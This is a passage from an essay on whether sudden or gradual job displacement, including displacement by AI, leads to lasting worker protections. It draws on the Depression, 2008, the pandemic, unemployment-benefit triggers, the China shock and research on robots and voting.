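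The Depression did not lead to better protection everywhere. About 6 million Germans were unemployed in early 1932, and Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

### Banks and borrowers in 2008

The next comparable crisis began as a recession in December 2007 and became a panic when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Employers cut about 8.7 million jobs, and unemployment rose from 5 percent to 10 percent by October 2009.

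Congress helped the banks within weeks. The House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue fund on 29 September 2008, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version four days later. In February 2009 it passed a stimulus of about $787 billion with no Republican votes in the House.

People who lost their jobs also got help. Emergency unemployment benefits began in July 2008, two months before Lehman failed, and continued until the end of 2013. By then, legislators had amended the original law 11 times, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). At their most generous, these and other benefits together lasted 99 weeks per person. The Congressional Research Service (2003) had counted eight earlier temporary extensions of unemployment benefits since 1958, all during serious economic declines. Congress tends to extend benefits in recessions, so gradual displacement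 without one would give it no obvious occasion to do so.

Households with mortgages did less well. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, report that about a quarter of American mortgages exceeded the value of the home during the crisis. In April 2009 the Senate rejected a proposal to let bankruptcy judges reduce such debts. In an earlier version of the paper, the three economists concluded that creditors, through bailouts, had used the political system more effectively than debtors. They suggest that organised groups, such as large banks, have a bigger advantage over dispersed ones, such as mortgage holders, when politics is polarised after a crisis.

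A sudden loss of office jobs could produce a similar imbalance. AI companies and large employers already have lobbyists and draft proposals, while most office workers have no union, so emergency legislation might protect firms or lenders first. But debtors have sometimes won. Mian and colleagues cite research linking farm foreclosures in the Depression to state laws that suspended debt payments, and note that Sweden and Finland weakened creditors' rights after their banking crises of the early 1990s.

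The 2008 crisis also made large policy responses politically possible only briefly. Opposition to the bailouts and the stimulus helped the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, grow in 2009. In November 2010, when unemployment was still above 9 percent, the Democrats lost 63 House seats and the majority they needed to pass another large stimulus.

### Relief within weeks in 2020

President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. Two weeks later he signed the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which the Senate had passed 96 to 0. It added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended them to self-employed people and sent most adults $1,200. Employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April, and unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to almost 15 percent in April.

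Senators voted before they had official figures on most of this damage. They did not need the figures, because they could see closed shops and restaurants in their own states. On 26 March, the morning after the vote, the government reported 3.3 million new benefit claims in a single week.

The response was fast partly because the job losses had a visible common cause. It was clear that the virus had emptied the restaurants. If a company bought AI software and then dismissed staff during a weak year for sales, people would have to work out which had caused the layoffs. Every member of Congress also had newly unemployed constituents, whereas mine closures had mostly concerned the members from a few districts.

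Hardly anyone blamed people for being out of work. Governments had ordered many of the businesses to close, and officials wanted people to stay at home, so the usual objection that generous benefits discourage people from looking for work carried little weight. Legislators also expected the emergency to be short, which made an expensive measure easier to accept. Trump was seeking re-election and had as much reason to want relief as the Democrats who controlled the House. Congress could also build on the existing unemployment system and its measures from 2008 and 2009.

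Sudden displacement by AI would share only some of these features. It could hit many districts at once, but the jobs would not come back when an emergency ended. Politicians might tell displaced workers to retrain. No industry lobbied for the virus, but the companies that profited from AI displacement would have a reason to defend it.

The 2020 losses were also much larger than those of an ordinary recession, so the effect of their speed on the response cannot be separated from the effect of their size. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026) puts the stimulus in Western economies at over 6 percent of GDP, but expresses doubt that governments would widen their deficits again for a "diffuse, slow moving threat". It also cites the inflation that followed the pandemic, which turned officials and voters against large spending programmes. This reason for doubt would apply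 to a sudden AI shock as well.

The speed of the job losses also made help harder to deliver. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* reports that the unemployment insurance system struggled to handle the number of claims, and that some people waited months for their money. A slow rise in claims would have given the offices time to hire staff and replace old computers, though they might not have done so.

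Most of the relief was temporary. The $600 supplement ended in July 2020, and the other special unemployment benefits ended in September 2021. Congress also raised payments to families with children in 2021 but let the increase expire at the end of that year, so in the terms of the commitment argument it was a transfer rather than a right. Child poverty, by a Census Bureau measure that counts government benefits, rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022.

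| Crisis | Rise in unemployment | First large federal help for people out of work | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | About 3 to 25 percent, 1929–33 | 33 months after the crash | Pensions, unemployment insurance, union rights |
| Financial crisis | 5 to 10 percent, 2007–09 | 7 months after the recession began | New financial regulation, but no permanent extension of unemployment benefits |
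| Pandemic | 3.5 to almost 15 percent, February–April 2020 | 2 weeks after the emergency declaration | Very little for people out of work |

The slowest of these three responses had the most lasting effects, and the fastest had very few. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but a quick vote in an emergency does not reliably predict what workers will have ten years later. The pessimists' argument holds only if a shock produces lasting rights as well as quick money.

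### Whether crises produce reform

*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Drazen and Easterly, 2001) used data from many countries to test the idea that only a severe crisis forces a government to reform. If the idea is right, countries in extreme trouble should later do better than countries in moderate trouble. This was true of countries with extreme inflation and of those where foreign currency cost far more on the black market than at the official rate. But Drazen and Easterly found no similar evidence for large budget deficits, large current account deficits (when a country spends more abroad than it earns there) or falling output per person. Falling output is the closest of these to a mass loss of jobs, so the study offers little support for the idea that such a loss would lead to reform.

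Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, explain how a crisis might end a political deadlock. In the model they use, two groups agree that the government must cut its deficit but disagree about who should pay. Whichever group gives in first pays more than half the cost, so each waits for the other to find the delay unbearable.

Suppose two groups must split a total cost of 100, and the one that gives in first pays 70 while the other pays 30. A group saves 40 if its rival gives in first. If there is a 10 percent chance of this happening in the next month, waiting that month has an expected value of 4, so the group holds out as long as the delay costs it less than 4. A crisis that suddenly raises the monthly cost of delay to 6 makes the group give in at once. If the monthly cost instead starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 a year, the group holds out for 12 years.

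This is a good argument for the pessimists, but it assumes that delay hurts both sides. Companies that profit from automation might lose nothing while displaced workers wait for help, and so have no reason to give in. Delay would hurt them only if workers spent less on their products, went on strike or caused disorder. A sudden shock might bring that about sooner, but it could also leave displaced workers too short of money to hold out.

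Alesina and colleagues tested the model with data from 1960 to 2003. They counted a country as being in a fiscal crisis if its deficit exceeded 4.75 percent of GDP, as it did in a quarter of their observations. A crisis was associated with a fall in the deficit within a year of 1.5 percentage points of GDP in countries without a directly elected president and 3.4 points in countries with one. Governments whose party also controlled the legislature cut their deficits more than others, and such reforms were more likely just after an election. Roosevelt had both a new mandate and a large majority in 1933.

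Exceptionally high deficits tend to fall whatever the government does, so part of the apparent response may be a return to normal. Alesina and colleagues also warn that the idea is difficult to test, because a country with no deficit problem has no need to fix one. More fundamentally, "reform" in these studies means lower deficits and lower inflation, and a government could achieve both by cutting unemployment benefits. Strong governments, which act soonest, may also be able to push most of the cost onto their opponents, according to Alesina and colleagues.

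*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2017), a survey with the same title as Drazen and Easterly's study, calls the idea that crises lead to reform one of the most widely accepted in political economics, but concludes that nobody yet fully understands how it works. None of this research directly tests whether sudden unemployment leads to better protection for workers.

### Weaker governments and the far right

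Financial crises can also make it harder to govern. Mian and colleagues compared countries' politics in the five years before and after such crises. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points from an average of 56 percent, and the opposition's share rose by 8 points from an average of 37 percent. The comparison includes new governments that took over after the crisis, so the change was not just voters punishing whoever had been in charge. In surveys across 60 countries, people also tended to move from the political centre towards the extremes.

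Mian and colleagues expected the weaker governments to pass fewer reforms, but they call their evidence for this "less clear-cut". They used scores for seven kinds of financial policy, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 means the fewest restrictions. Many scores changed after a crisis, but typically by much less than 0.1. For comparison, adopting Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, would raise a country's score for banking supervision by about 0.33. Their estimates for large reforms in either direction were too imprecise to show whether crises had made such reforms more or less common.

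Some policy changes after banking crises tightened regulation or increased state ownership of banks. These changes are setbacks only if liberalisation was the right response, which is doubtful just after a bank collapse. The evidence that crises weaken governments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that weakened governments do nothing.

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, the far-right share of the vote rose by about 30 percent, so a party on 6 percent would rise to about 8 percent. Far-left parties did not gain as much. In recent decades the far-right category includes populist parties that accept elections, so it is broader than fascism.

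*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary of research by three economists, reports that demonstrations, riots and general strikes together more than doubled after financial crises. Sudden losses can therefore set off mass protest, the kind of organisation that pessimists hope for. But votes moved mainly to parties that often blamed foreigners or minorities, and such parties might respond to displacement by restricting immigration. Most of these effects faded within ten years, though parliaments still contained more parties.

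Ordinary recessions had little or no effect of this kind, and severe slumps without a financial crash had much weaker effects than financial crises. A large economic shock is evidently not enough to radicalise voters. Funke and colleagues suggest that people see financial crises as inexcusable, because they result from favouritism and policy failures, but may excuse a slump that follows a war or a rise in oil prices. They also mention that bank bailouts are unpopular and that inequality may increase, but they did not test which explanation is right.

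If blame is the reason, the political response to sudden displacement by AI would depend on whether voters see it as technological progress that nobody controls or as a decision by companies they can name. A rescue of failing AI companies after a stock market crash would probably lead more voters to see it as the companies' decision. A severe financial crisis can also bring a stronger government to power, as happened with the New Deal, but that case is an exception to the average pattern.

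### A slow rise that recession rules miss

A government can write rules that increase help automatically, so that the help doesn't depend on the political mood. But many of these rules measure how much unemployment has risen recently, so they can miss gradual displacement because the baseline rises along with unemployment.

The economist Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve official, devised the well-known Sahm rule as an automatic trigger for relief programmes, as she explains in *The Sahm Rule and expertise on recessions*. The rule signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest such average in the previous 12 months.

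Suppose unemployment starts at 4 percent and rises steadily by 0.36 points a year. After 15 years it would be 9.4 percent, nearly as high as after the 2008 crisis. The Sahm rule would never fire, because the current rate would never be more than 0.36 points above the lowest rate of the previous year. The rule would still be working as a recession indicator, since a slow and steady rise is not a recession, but a law that used it to decide when displaced workers get help would never give them any.

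Actual increases in unemployment can be about this slow. Fortune (2025) reported that American unemployment rose from 4.2 percent in November 2024 to 4.6 percent in November 2025, and that the country was close to triggering the rule. The rule can also be triggered when no recession follows, as happened in July 2024, according to *A Year With No Jobs—But No Recession* (2026) in Sahm's newsletter, Stay-At-Home Macro.

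The United States already has a permanent programme, called Extended Benefits, that adds 13 or 20 weeks of payments when unemployment in a state is high. States can choose among several tests for starting it. One of the options requires the state's average unemployment rate over three months to meet two conditions:

1. It is at least 6.5 percent.
2. It is at least 110 percent of the rate in the same months of either of the two previous years.

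On the slow path, unemployment reaches 6.5 percent after almost seven years. The rate two years earlier was 0.72 points lower, so the second condition holds as long as

u ≥ 1.1 × (u − 0.72)

where u is the current rate. This is true only while u is 7.92 percent or less. A rise of 0.72 points is a large proportion of a low rate but a small proportion of a high one. The extra payments therefore stop in about year 11, although unemployment is higher than when they began and is still rising.

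| Year | Unemployment | Compared with two years earlier | Sahm rule | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.80% | 114.2% | No signal | Off |
| 7 | 6.52% | 112.4% | No signal | On |
| 10 | 7.60% | 110.5% | No signal | On |
| 11 | 7.96% | 109.9% | No signal | Off |
| 15 | 9.40% | 108.3% | No signal | Off |

The programme pays for 20 weeks instead of 13 if the rate is at least 8 percent and passes the 110 percent test. On the slow path, the rate narrowly fails that test when it reaches 8 percent, so nobody ever receives the longer payments.

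Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 9.4 percent in one year and then stays there. The Sahm rule signals a recession in the third month, and Extended Benefits start in the seventh. The benefits stop at the end of the third year because unemployment is no longer much higher than it was two years earlier. People get help much sooner when job losses are sudden, but because the benefits depend on a recent rise in unemployment, they end even if the jobs do not return.

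Something similar happened after 2008, when high unemployment lasted so long that the comparison with earlier years became too hard to meet. Congress temporarily let states compare with the past three years instead of two, and the Congressional Research Service's *UI* reports that 31 states made the change. By late October 2013, when national unemployment was still about 7 percent, no state qualified for Extended Benefits. On the slow path, a three-year comparison would keep the payments going until unemployment reached 11.88 percent in about year 22. A small rule change can therefore make a large difference, but Congress made this one in response to an obvious crisis.

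### Triggers tied to a fixed level

A fixed-level trigger depends on how high unemployment is, not how quickly it rose. With a 6.5 percent threshold and no comparison with earlier years, extra payments on the slow path would still begin in about year 7, but they would continue until unemployment fell below the threshold.

The Economic Policy Institute estimated what such a rule would have done after the 2008 crisis. If payments had stopped only when a state's unemployment fell to 5 percent, 37 states that offered no extended benefits in 2014 would have offered them, as would 21 states in 2016. With a 6 percent cut-off, the numbers would have been 27 and 7. A government that sets the cut-off is therefore deciding how much persistent unemployment to treat as normal, and this decision matters for current bills that would tie aid to the unemployment rate.

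Most states already had one fixed-level test. NELP's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015), from a workers' rights organisation, notes that all but 12 had adopted a 6 percent trigger that did not depend on comparison with earlier years. But this test uses the insured unemployment rate, which covers only people receiving regular unemployment benefits. If that rate were 40 percent of the total rate, it would reach 6 percent only when total unemployment reached 15 percent, in about year 31 of the slow path. Hiring freezes could also raise the total rate while hardly affecting the insured rate, because young people who have never held a job cannot claim benefits. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers*, a study for Congress, found that tests based on the total rate cover substantially more people who have used up their regular benefits.

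The insured unemployment rate can also mislead during a sudden crisis. Bell, Hedin and colleagues point out in *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* that it excludes people who have moved from regular benefits to extended ones. During the pandemic, the rate could therefore fall because people had been out of work long enough to move to extended benefits, and that fall could end those benefits.

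Fixed levels have disadvantages too. A state where unemployment is high for reasons unrelated to displacement would pay extended benefits almost permanently, which costs money and may lead some people to take longer to find work. The rate can also rise for fairly benign reasons. Employ America (2026) links a recent increase of about one percentage point in American unemployment partly to a surge in the number of people aged 30 to 64 who were working or looking for work, and finds the weakness concentrated among people under 30. A trigger based on the overall rate does not distinguish between these two groups.

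A third design would keep the Sahm rule's half-point threshold but measure the rise from a fixed base year. On the slow path it would fire after about 1.4 years, when unemployment had reached only 4.5 percent. It would also produce more false alarms, particularly if unemployment had been unusually low in the base year, and legislators would have to decide when to reset the base year. To limit the harm from false alarms, they could use this trigger to start an inquiry or a hearing and reserve automatic payments for a higher level of unemployment.

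## Voting and policy after robots and import competition

Policies triggered by unemployment take effect only when a national or state rate moves, but voters can react to job losses that barely change it. After 2000, American factories lost jobs to both Chinese imports and industrial robots. The losses from imports were fast and concentrated in a limited number of places, and politicians talked about them often. Robots displaced fewer workers, more slowly, and politicians hardly mentioned them. Researchers have compared hundreds of places with different exposure to each, but imports and robots differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of pace.

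### The China shock

The China shock began after the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, estimate that it eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American factory jobs between 2000 and 2007. They call this about a quarter of the decline in factory jobs, but factory employment fell by about 3.4 million in those years, so their estimate is closer to half. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, puts the share at 59.3 percent for 2001 to 2019. She equates this with about 4 million jobs, but that is close to the entire fall in factory employment in those years.

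Job losses from Chinese imports were small nationally, but workers' exposure to those imports was uneven. Layoffs and business closures end roughly 30 million American jobs a year, according to *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington. Chinese imports eliminated between 210,000 and 290,000 a year, less than 1 percent of that total. Of all workers, 82 percent had no measured exposure, while about 5 percent worked in industries where imports grew very quickly. The ten hardest-hit commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market, had 5.8 times the average exposure.

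The damage in these places lasted. By 2019, commuting zones with exposure one standard deviation higher had lost an extra one in seven of their factory workers. New jobs outside manufacturing had offset the number lost by 2013, but most paid less, and they went largely to young people, women, immigrants and US-born Hispanics. Most existing factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly and they became less likely to move away.

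Autor and colleagues attribute 56 percent of the long decline in factory employment to fewer young people starting factory work. The best-known example of sudden job loss therefore happened largely through reduced hiring, as gradual displacement does. Although the closure of a furniture plant was a sudden shock to its town, teenagers who would once have expected to work there experienced the loss gradually.

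### A political effect that took nine years

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared congressional districts by how much Chinese imports had grown in the industries that employed local people. To exclude changes in American demand, they used only the growth that came from China's rising capacity to export.

Exposure made no difference to which party won a district until 2010, when exposed districts became more likely to elect Republicans. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of a Republican winning rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. This result was barely statistically significant, and the Republican share of the vote did not clearly rise. Republicans seem to have gained by winning close races.

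Republican gains went mainly to the party's conservative wing. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, liberal Democrats gained instead. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of county. People in exposed areas also watched more Fox News and gave more money to candidates at both ends of the political spectrum. In presidential elections, exposed counties moved towards the Republicans. Autor and colleagues call the evidence for this realignment "strong though not definitive".

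People in these places clearly reacted to losing work, which supports the first step in the pessimists' argument when the loss is fast and concentrated. But the political response was far from coordinated. Places moved in opposite directions depending on who lived there, and districts that elect conservative Republicans are unlikely to support the same law as districts that elect liberal Democrats.

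The delay also suggests that a quick loss does not necessarily bring a quick reaction. Most of the jobs had gone by 2007, but the effect on seats appeared only in 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Discontent may have accumulated until it passed a threshold, as in the Jones and Baumgartner model, or the financial crisis may have prompted voters to react and the Tea Party may have given them candidates to support. The district data cannot separate these explanations.

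### Robots and the right

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, assemble and pack goods without a human operator. They spread more steadily than Chinese imports did. The United States had about 1.3 robots per thousand workers in 2009 and 1.7 in 2015, according to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018).

*Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* cites estimates that each robot eliminates three jobs in the United States and about two in German manufacturing, where new service jobs made up for the loss. Other researchers cite six for the United States. With about 80,000 more robots every eight years, these estimates imply 240,000 to 480,000 American jobs lost over that period, or 30,000 to 60,000 a year. At their peak, Chinese imports eliminated roughly four to ten times as many jobs each year.

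In a 2019 paper, the political economists Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They found that support for nationalist and radical-right parties rose more in regions more exposed to robots. They also measured the exposure of individual voters. They couldn't rely on people's current jobs, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and became a security guard would look unexposed. Instead, they used characteristics such as age and education to predict which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, and found the same move to the right among more exposed voters.

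Frey and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. From 2012, when Mitt Romney ran, to 2016, when Donald Trump ran, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th. When the researchers compared counties within the same state and adjusted for differences in population, industry and trade, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points.

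They also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had stopped increasing a few years before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided the result. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the election was close than that robots were especially important. It also assumes that nothing else would have changed, including what the candidates said.

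### A million missing votes

A party's share of the vote can rise because people switch sides or because its opponents stay at home. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) studied the second possibility by measuring voter turnout in response to both robots and Chinese imports.

The study examined changes in the number of votes in each county from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016. It measured exposure to robots by weighting the national growth of robots in each industry by the share of local workers in that industry in 1990. For example, a town had high exposure if half its workers made cars and car factories across the country installed many robots. The study measured exposure to Chinese imports in a similar way.

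Simply comparing high and low exposure could mislead, because a state that weakened its unions, for instance, might see both less political activity and less pressure on firms to install robots. Chugunova and her co-authors therefore used robot adoption in five European countries to predict adoption in the United States, since an American state's union laws do not affect how many robots European factories buy. Similarly, they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict American imports from China. They also adjusted for migration, changes in the number of adult citizens, and spending on campaign advertisements.

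The table shows the effect of a one standard deviation increase in each kind of exposure.

| | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in factory employment | About −1 point | About −5 points |
| Yearly household income per adult | −$571 | −$762 |
| Growth in presidential votes | −1.0 point | No clear effect |
| Growth in House votes | −1.3 points | +1.8 points, weak evidence |

Robots and Chinese imports reduced incomes by similar amounts, but only robots clearly reduced voting. The estimated fall in presidential voting due to robots is fairly precise, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 1.5 points. For Chinese imports, the range runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 1.7, so a small decline remains possible. Autor and colleagues interpret their own evidence as showing that import competition raised turnout.

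To express the effect in votes, Chugunova and colleagues estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout by about 1 percentage point. There were about 1,500 adult citizens for every 1,000 workers, and they calculate that each robot cost 13 votes. Over eight years, this comes to

80,000 robots × 13 votes ≈ 1 million votes

One percent of 1,500 is 15, not 13, and using 15 would make the total 1.2 million. Either total is about 1 percent of the votes cast in a presidential election. Both totals assume that robots did not affect turnout in places that had none, because the method measures only differences between places.

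Each robot seems to have reduced the number of votes by more than the number of jobs, so some of the people who stopped voting must have kept their jobs or never had one in a factory. In a national survey, people whose background suggested a job at high risk from robots were also less likely to have voted. A one standard deviation increase in risk lowered the chance of voting by about 12 percentage points, from an average of 71 percent. This result is weaker evidence, because the researchers predicted people's risk partly from their education and their father's occupation, which may affect voting in other ways.

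Lower turnout could account for some of the rise in Trump's vote share. Suppose 803 people vote in a county, split evenly between the parties, and 13 Democrats then stay at home. The Republican share rises from 50 to 50.8 percent although nobody has changed sides. That is similar to the rise Frey and colleagues estimate for each additional robot per thousand workers, which is between 0.5 and 1.2 points after adjusting for other differences between counties. The example shows the most that turnout could contribute, because it assumes all the missing voters were Democrats, and nobody knows whether most of them were.

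### What the contrast says about pace

Pessimists could take this as support, because the slower, less visible loss made people withdraw from politics while the faster one kept them voting. Withdrawal is worse for displaced workers than neglect, because voting is their main remaining source of influence once employers stop needing them.

Chugunova and her co-authors offer a different explanation, based on what people think a government can do. They showed 835 Americans a news story about layoffs and varied the cause. When the cause was automation, 49.5 percent called the layoffs inevitable and 6 percent said the federal government could have prevented them. When the cause was trade, the figures were 30.3 and 21 percent. People who think no government can stop automation have less reason to vote, however quickly it happens. If this is right, sudden displacement by AI could also lower turnout.

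Campaigns may have further discouraged voting in areas exposed to robots. Fewer and cheaper presidential campaign advertisements ran there, and they were more likely to link jobs with trade and less likely to mention social security. If parties spend less on people who rarely vote, those people have even less reason to vote.

The turnout study could not have detected an effect of pace, because its model includes only the number of robots that arrived. Suppose county A gains two robots per thousand workers between 2000 and 2008 and none in the next period, while county B gains one in each period. The model predicts that turnout falls by a total of 2 points in both. Comparing counties like these directly would be a better test, because the losses would come twice as fast in one county, while the technology, the total exposure and probably the explanation for the losses would be the same.

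### Blame and slow decline

People who lose work to machines may vote against trade and immigration rather than automation. In a 2022 article, the political scientist Nicole Wu used a national survey from the 2016 election to compare workers by how easily machines could do their jobs. Those at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she adjusted for the usual explanations of these views. She argues that people blame foreigners for insecurity that technology has caused. Diana Mutz, another political scientist, similarly argued in 2021 that many Americans mistakenly blame trade for the loss of factory jobs that automation eliminated, and that this turns them against trade.

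Economists dispute how many jobs automation eliminated, so it is unclear how mistaken people were to blame trade. If imports caused half of the decline in factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, blaming trade was reasonable. The economist Susan Houseman has argued that automation explains little of that decline, because the growth in factory productivity that people attribute to robots came mostly from the computer industry.

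People do blame technology when asked about it. In a 2014 survey of Americans without work, 35 percent gave technology as a reason they were out of work, and 32 percent gave jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58 percent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. But no politician made an issue of automation. The database of political advertisements that Chugunova and colleagues used had categories for trade and for jobs, but none for automation.

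A slow decline can also change how people vote without anyone losing a job. In a 2020 article, the political scientist Thomas Kurer used long-running surveys of the same people in three rich democracies. He found that routine workers who kept their jobs while their occupation lost standing tended to move towards conservative and right-wing populist parties. He attributes this to a sense of falling behind other groups, which workers can feel without becoming poor. Many American factory workers were in a similar position after the China shock, since they kept their jobs while their pay and their town's workforce changed.

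Kurer's finding counts against the idea that gradual losses go unnoticed, because these workers reacted to a decline too slow to appear in layoff figures. But people who have kept their jobs cannot claim unemployment benefits or retraining, and they may care more about lost status than lost income. Kurer doubts that ordinary welfare programmes would win such voters back, which may partly explain why welfare payments have not kept displaced workers from drifting towards populists.

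### Help for workers who lost jobs to trade

The United States already had a programme for workers who lost jobs to imports when the China shock began. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to make lower tariffs acceptable to unions. It offered retraining, help with moving, and income after regular unemployment benefits ran out. The original rules were so strict that no worker qualified until 1969. Congress relaxed them in 1974, and in 1980 more than 500,000 people received payments, most of them from the car industry. Congress cut the programme the following year.

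Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress designed for workers who lose their jobs to imports, did little for those displaced by Chinese competition. In a 2013 study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured how government payments changed when a commuting zone's imports from China rose by $1,000 per worker. Total payments rose by about $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents of this, while federal disability and retirement benefits accounted for about $18.

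Workers could get help only if they, their union or their employer petitioned for it and investigators agreed that trade had caused the layoffs. Until 2009, the law excluded most service workers. It never covered workers who lost their jobs to automation. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan proposed including them in 2019, but Congress did not pass his bill. People whom factories never hired could not qualify either, although they account for much of the long decline in employment.

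The programme seems to have helped at least some of those it reached. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones, which is close to a random experiment. He found that people who received retraining earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. An earlier evaluation for the Department of Labor, however, found that participants earned less than similar unemployed people four years later.

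Government assistance may also have reduced political anger. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, found that George W. Bush lost more votes in 2004 where people had lost jobs to foreign competition than where they had lost them for other reasons. Bush's losses were smaller where the government had approved more of these workers for assistance. Help may therefore be able to reach people before they turn to extremes, but it may also remove the pressure for larger measures, as Boin and colleagues suggest for other creeping crises.

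Congress let the authorisation lapse for the programme it had designed to help workers who lost jobs to trade, even though import competition had been a leading political issue for at least six years. Since July 2022, the Department of Labor has not been able to approve new groups of workers.

### Tariffs

Anger about trade did produce tariffs. Members of Congress had responded earlier, but their votes did not change national policy much. Autor and colleagues cite a 2015 study by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that representatives from districts more exposed to imports voted more often for protectionist bills. The effect was about twice as strong in competitive districts as in safe ones, which suggests that these members were responding to their voters.

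The large policy change came in 2018 and 2019, when Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. By then China had been in the World Trade Organization for 17 years, and its exports to the United States had been roughly stable since about 2010. The tariffs did not bring the growth in factory jobs he had promised, and prices rose. Even so, 80 percent of Republican voters favoured the tariffs in a 2019 poll, while 37 percent agreed that tariffs hurt the United States more than China. Autor and colleagues report that people in places the tariffs protected became more likely to support Trump in 2020.

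Voters therefore rewarded a policy that had not restored their jobs. This is a problem for the policy link, which assumes that pressure from displaced workers leads to measures that protect them. A government can satisfy that pressure more easily by acting against a cause of job loss that voters already dislike.

Tariffs also don't help workers displaced by robots, and they may increase the number of such workers. A manufacturer can cut labour costs by buying parts abroad or by installing machines. Chugunova and colleagues point out that machines become the better choice if tariffs make foreign parts expensive. People angry about trade keep voting and get tariffs, which may expose people displaced by machines, who vote less, to more automation.

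Employers' interests may explain why trade got a stronger response than robots. When Chinese furniture arrived, American furniture makers and their workers both wanted protection and could lobby together. When an owner buys a robot, only the workers object, and AI divides the two groups in the same way. Chugunova and her co-authors suggest that legislators may act on job losses mainly when owners and workers want the same thing.

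### Whether AI will repeat the China shock

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is optimistic about AI because he thinks it is "following the same playbook" as the China shock. Unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization, cheap Chinese parts helped American firms, and manufacturing output kept growing. He expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. His argument concerns national totals, but the China shock did its damage in particular local economies.

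David Autor, who helped to name the China shock, disagrees with comparing AI to it. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that AI will displace workers but will have "a very different texture". Chinese competition hurt American firms by forcing them to lower their prices, but he expects AI to make many firms more productive. He also expects AI to affect particular tasks across the economy, rather than particular industries and regions.

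EIG also rejects the comparison, for more optimistic reasons. Most workers in occupations where AI could do at least half the tasks have a university degree, while most of those exposed to Chinese imports had no more than a high school education. Better-paid and better-educated workers have recovered more easily from past shocks. AI exposure is also spread much more evenly across the country. The ten most exposed commuting zones have only 1.2 times the average exposure, compared with 5.8 times for Chinese imports. If AI eliminated 5 percent of jobs in an average area and losses were proportional to exposure, these ten would lose 6 percent. If losses were as concentrated as exposure to Chinese imports was, the ten worst-hit areas would lose 29 percent.

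This is a strong argument that AI would do less damage to individual towns. EIG adds that central banks can offset a national fall in spending by cutting interest rates, but can do little for a few depressed counties. It acknowledges that its argument would weaken if AI displaced workers much faster or in much larger numbers than imports did. It thinks this is unlikely because data centres take time to build, and because rapid economic growth would accompany such losses.

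Job losses spread evenly across the country may do less economic damage, but their political effect is uncertain. Few members of Congress would represent a district where AI was the dominant issue, as imports were in some factory towns, but nearly all would have some affected constituents, as they did in 2020. Educated workers also vote more than average and may be harder to ignore. The political effect would also be harder to measure, because researchers detected the effects of imports and robots by comparing heavily exposed places with others, and this works poorly when exposure is almost the same everywhere.

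### AI hiring and the 2024 election

The first study of AI's effect on American elections found a shift toward the Democrats. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) counted job advertisements that mentioned AI skills in 2,715 counties and compared the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. Where the share of such advertisements rose by an extra 0.1 percentage points, the Democratic vote share was 3.4 points higher than it would otherwise have been. They found no effect between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released and AI hiring spread.

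Antoniades and his co-authors suggest two reasons. AI investment improved the local economy, and politically moderate voters rewarded the party in power. AI jobs also attracted university graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. The effect was about 5 points in Republican strongholds and about 2 in Democratic ones. The proportion of graduates had not risen in the strongly Republican counties, so the researchers attribute the change there to the better economy.

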